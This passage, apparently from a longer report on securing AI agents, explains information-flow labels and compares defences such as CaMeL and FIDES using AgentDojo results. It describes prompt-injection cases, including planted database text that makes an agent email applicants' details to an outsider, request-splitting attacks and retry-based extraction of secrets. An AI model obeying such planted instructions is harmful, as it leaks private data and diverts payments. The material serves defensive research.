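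When an agent combines data from several sources, the software combines their labels conservatively. It takes the intersection of the reader lists, so only people who could read every source may read the result. If any source was untrusted, so is the result. The software normally treats everything in the model's context as a source, because it can't easily tell which passages influenced a particular sentence.

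### One request with three sources

An insurance broker emails the personnel manager at Tarn Scales to ask about parental leave. The manager asks the assistant to draft a reply, and the assistant reads three items:

| Source | Who may read it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki page on parental leave | All staff | Yes |
| Personnel file with the medical note | Personnel department | Yes |
| The broker's email | The manager and the broker | No |

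The people who may read the draft are

{all staff} ∩ {personnel department} ∩ {manager, broker} = {manager}

and the draft is untrusted because the email is. With both rules in force, the software makes these decisions:

| Next step | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Show the draft to the manager | Allow | The manager may read all three sources |
| Look up another wiki page | Allow | It changes nothing and sends nothing outside |
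| Email the draft to the broker | Refuse | The broker may not read the wiki page or the file |
| Search the web using text from the draft | Refuse | The search company may not read the sources |
| Post the draft to the personnel department | Refuse | The department did not receive the broker's email |
| Change an employee's leave dates | Refuse | Untrusted text may have influenced the decision |

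Blocking the post to the department was probably a false alarm, and the software could ask the manager instead. Blocking the email to the broker is more useful, because the draft could mention the colleague's medical reasons even if the broker planted nothing.

The checks also have to cover the agent's answers, because EchoLeak sent data out through an image in one. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless by default, but Microsoft's *Information-flow control* suggests treating displayed links to unapproved sites as public channels.

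If every message had to satisfy both rules, the assistant couldn't answer most outside email. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) allow a message to be sent if it satisfies either rule. If Tarn Scales made its leave policy public and the assistant didn't open the personnel file, the manager and the broker would both be allowed to read the draft, so the assistant could send the reply.

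But the looser version also lets an agent send out secrets if it has read nothing untrusted, on the assumption that the user intended this. The assistant that put Orrin's failure rate into a web search had read only an internal test report, so the looser version would have allowed that search. A company should therefore always apply the secrecy rule to web searches.

### Declassification and endorsement

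Some exceptions are legitimate. Declassification lets data go to people outside its reader list, and endorsement lets the agent treat untrusted data as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an emailed to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential action. The user can approve ten actions, or check the email once and endorse it. The researchers offer no similar shortcut for declassification, because whether someone may share a secret depends heavily on the situation.

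Exceptions can also depend on the form of the data. In the design by Costa and colleagues, the agent can ask an isolated model a yes-or-no question about an email, such as whether it requests a meeting. A one-bit answer can't contain a planted instruction, so a company might let the agent act on it. Limiting the answer to one bit protects secrets less well, because the secret itself may be a single bit, such as whether Tarn Scales would accept a 25% discount.

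### CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems from 2025 combine labels with a design Willison proposed in 2023. In that design, one model plans and never sees untrusted text, while a second reads that text but has no tools.

Debenedetti and colleagues developed the first system, CaMeL. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describe how it works:

1. The planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short Python program to do the task.
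2. An interpreter runs the program and stores each tool result in a labelled variable, whose contents the planner never sees.
3. When the program needs to summarise a text or extract something from it, the reading model does so and returns a value.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy for that tool.

Planted text can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step, so a document can't make the program send email unless the program already has a step that does. However, the fixed program doesn't protect the values it uses. If it takes a recipient's address from an email, an attacker can supply the address, and only the policy check can stop the message.

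Costa and colleagues at Microsoft developed the second system, FIDES. Its planner still chooses one action at a time and sees the results, but if part of a result has a stricter label than the current context, the software replaces that part with a variable name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents, ask an isolated model about them, or read them itself. If the planner reads them, the context takes on the stricter label, and the software may refuse later actions.

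FIDES can therefore handle tasks in which a document determines the next step, which are difficult for CaMeL because it writes the program before reading anything. FIDES guarantees that labelled data doesn't pass directly to a forbidden recipient, but an observer may still be able to learn something from the agent's choice of actions.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings, and planted instructions meant to divert the agent. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on it with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the number of successful attacks in separate tests, excluding those the researchers considered misjudged.

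| Agent | Policy checks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Off | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary | On | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES | Off | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES | On | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policy checks stopped every attack, even for the ordinary agent, but they cut that agent's average completion rate from 84% to 42%. FIDES also hides untrusted text in variables, which raised the rate to 50%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

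The perfect security result depends partly on the set-up. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a company doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will write to.

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks. According to Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL's developers recorded two successful attacks. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment following instructions in a document. In the other, the agent only quoted hotel reviews, but the benchmark counted this as a successful attack. These figures don't show whether CaMeL is better than FIDES, because the tests differed.

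### Successors in 2026

Later systems are designed to complete more tasks or close gaps in the tracking. Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES. Its planner has access to the labels and policies, so it can avoid opening an untrusted document just before a consequential action.

Peters-Gill and colleagues studied agents that delegate to other agents. Even if every agent runs CaMeL, one agent can copy a stranger's text into a request to a second agent, which treats the whole request as its user's instructions. In their demonstration, text planted in a database of job applicants made another agent email the applicants' details to an outsider. Their system, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output.

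Garby and colleagues used a proof checker to verify the label tracking in their own system, LLMbda. They also found errors in CaMeL's tracking. In a simplified version of one error, a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "poor" if an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL leaves the variable labelled public even though its value shows that the balance isn't low. An outsider can't write this program, because the planner doesn't read the outsider's text, but the planner might write something similar by mistake.

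*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) presents ELBA, in which an agent that has read untrusted text can keep using tools whose policies allow it.

| System | Test | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRUDENTIA | AgentDojo, with o3-mini | 59.1% without human approval, against 50.1% for FIDES | None in a separate browsing test, against 15–61% with no defence |
| Multi-CaMeL | AgentDojo, with tools divided among several agents | Fewer than with no defence, though the loss was smaller for the strongest models | 0.0%, against 0.2% for separate CaMeL agents and 12.9% with no defence |
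| LLMbda | AgentDojo banking tasks | About twice CaMeL's rate with policy checks | 2 of 1,296 |
| ELBA | AgentDojo Slack tasks | About twice CaMeL's rate with policy checks | None |

Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off CaMeL's policy checks in both versions, so their results cover only the separation of instructions from data.

AgentDojo's standard attacks are now too weak against strong models to show differences between defences. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them in the multi-agent test without any defence, as did all four models in the ELBA study. The ELBA study therefore simulated a complete failure of the model by giving the planted instructions to a sub-agent as its task. Without policies, 16% to 42% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded, even though the model offered no resistance, but the share of tasks completed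 under attack fell from 67–76% to 40–48%.

That loss of usefulness is the main argument for filters. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested several defences on newly written attacks, which succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence. CaMeL reduced this to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of tasks. The best alternative let 7.5% of attacks through and completed 90% of tasks. The test may have been small, since all these percentages are consistent with a sample of just 40 cases. Even so, a company might reasonably use a filter for everyday work and reserve fixed rules for tools that can send out secrets or move money.

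Microsoft (2026) added FIDES to Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, has a similar experimental option. When this option is on, GitHub's connector labels material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. An agent that has read both kinds of material can't then post publicly, which would block the GitHub attack that Willison described.

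The Copilot CLI option doesn't yet cover every tool or connectors from other suppliers. To add a supplier's connector through Microsoft's experimental gateway, someone has to describe each tool's output, write code to label it and choose a policy. Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools may end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies.

### When the combination needs a stricter label

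The usual way of merging labels doesn't solve the aggregation problem, because the merged label depends only on the sources' labels and not on what the sources reveal together. In the salary case, all staff may read both the pay scale and the directory, so all staff may read the result. The software would stop the assistant from sending the project budget to the outside contractor, but would still let every engineer see what the others earn.

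Lahjouji and Colaco conclude that information-flow control is the only mechanism in their survey that covers both leaks from combined data and leaks that build up over several sessions. It covers them only if the company adds its own rules, because labels can record which sources went into a result, but someone has to decide which combinations need more protection.

Tarn Scales could write a rule for a named combination. It tags the pay scale "pay by grade" and the directory "grade by name", and each result inherits the tags of its sources. The rule limits anything with both tags to the personnel department, so the readers of the budget become

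{all staff} ∩ {all staff} ∩ {personnel department} = {personnel department}

This would also restrict a budget that shows only the total cost of the project. To avoid that, ordinary software could calculate the total and declassify only that number. But comparing the totals from before and after an engineer joins would reveal that engineer's pay, so the rule has to account for earlier results.

Tallam describes a system by Palumbo and colleagues that records how tool results and messages led to one another and checks policies against the whole record. With this system, agents' compliance with policies rose from 48% to 93%. Such a record would let the software detect a forbidden combination of data even if the agent assembled it over many steps.

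**Running totals.** To protect the intelligence agency's telephone book, the software has to count entries. Every entry is the same kind of data, so a rule for named combinations does not help. Costa and colleagues note that an agent's software could keep a history of labelled actions and check rules against it. Tarn Scales might require approval once a user's results have drawn on 50 different customer records.

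A total per task is easy to keep, but a user can get around it by starting a new task after every 40 records. A total per user prevents this, though it has to cover every agent the user can reach and the notes they save. A total per recipient is also useful for data that leaves the company, because five employees might each send the same distributor 40 records without knowing about the others.

Tallam also cites an attack that splits a request into parts that look harmless but together break a policy. It succeeded 71% of the time across 14 company scenarios. A total for the whole request might catch attacks that gather too many records, but catching others would require a rule about the particular combination.

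Differential privacy provides a mathematically based running total of the privacy loss from releasing statistics. Each release has its own loss, ε, and in the simplest calculation these add up, so ten reports at 0.1 each would use up a budget of 1. This works for averages and counts, but not for a message that has to state a particular customer's discount.

**Listing the combinations.** A company with 40 kinds of data has 780 possible pairs, 9,880 groups of three and 658,008 groups of five. The conclusions in TOP-Bench needed up to five pieces of data, so a list of pairs would miss many of them. Some conclusions also depend on facts from outside the company, which carry no labels.

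It is more practical to start from the conclusions that need protection, such as individual pay, health and unannounced deals, and work back to the data that could reveal them. A language model can suggest combinations of data for a person to review. This should cover the most obvious cases, but any combination the reviewer misses will get only the ordinary merged label.

### Objections and replies

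*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the well-known problem of label explosion, in which labels spread until every item carries all of them. The agent can then do very little without approval. FIDES showed that hiding data in variables slows the spread. Starting each task with an empty context also slows it.

The same paper suggests graded labels that estimate how much of each source an output contains. These would restrict fewer results, but they replace a firm rule with an estimate that could be wrong. Costa and colleagues mention a safer method, which is to identify the passages that influenced an answer and regenerate it from those alone. The new answer then needs only the labels of those passages.

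Information-flow control can't correct a label that was wrong at the source. Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its only readers, although someone might have shared it more widely. GitHub's rule labels private repositories as trusted, which is wrong if an employee has pasted a stranger's text into one. On the Tarn Scales wiki, the false address for the accountant would be labelled trusted because a member of staff typed it.

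Treating unlabelled data as both secret and untrusted is part of the remedy. A company can also replace the simple trusted label with a list of everyone who could have written the data. When sources merge, the software combines their lists, so a result based on a contractor's page and a manager's page would list both people. A payment policy could then require that the list include only members of the payroll team.

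**Tasks that depend on untrusted text.** In AgentDojo's banking tests, 43.8% of tasks require the agent to read data before it can decide what to do. In both successful attacks on LLMbda, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow the payment instructions in it, but an attacker had replaced the file's contents. Because the user had authorised the agent to follow those instructions, labels could stop the attack only by blocking the legitimate task too.

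A company can limit which details the agent takes from the text. When a supplier emails an invoice to Tarn Scales, the agent could take the amount from the email but look up the account number in the controlled database of payment details. A person would then approve the amount. An attacker could still send an inflated invoice but couldn't redirect the payment.

An assistant's choice of action can leak sensitive data. Suppose it emails one supplier if an internal test fails and another if the test passes. Neither message mentions the test, but a supplier who knows the arrangement learns the result. The number of actions can also leak data. If the assistant contacts a delivery firm once for each late order, the firm can count the late orders.

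FIDES does not prevent secrets from leaking through the agent's choice of action. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker guarantee because a full one would in practice forbid almost any externally visible action once the agent had read a secret. LLMbda does track secrets that affect the choice of action, but its proof doesn't cover what an observer learns from whether a program finishes. Observing this once reveals little, but Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL's software retries after a refusal, so an attacker who could keep triggering retries might recover a whole secret one bit at a time.

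These leaks usually reveal much less than a copied document would, and an outsider would find most of them hard to exploit. For its most sensitive data, a company can limit retries and decide which outside calls the agent will make before it reads anything. The assistant could send the delivery firm one combined request each evening, padded to the same length however many orders were late.
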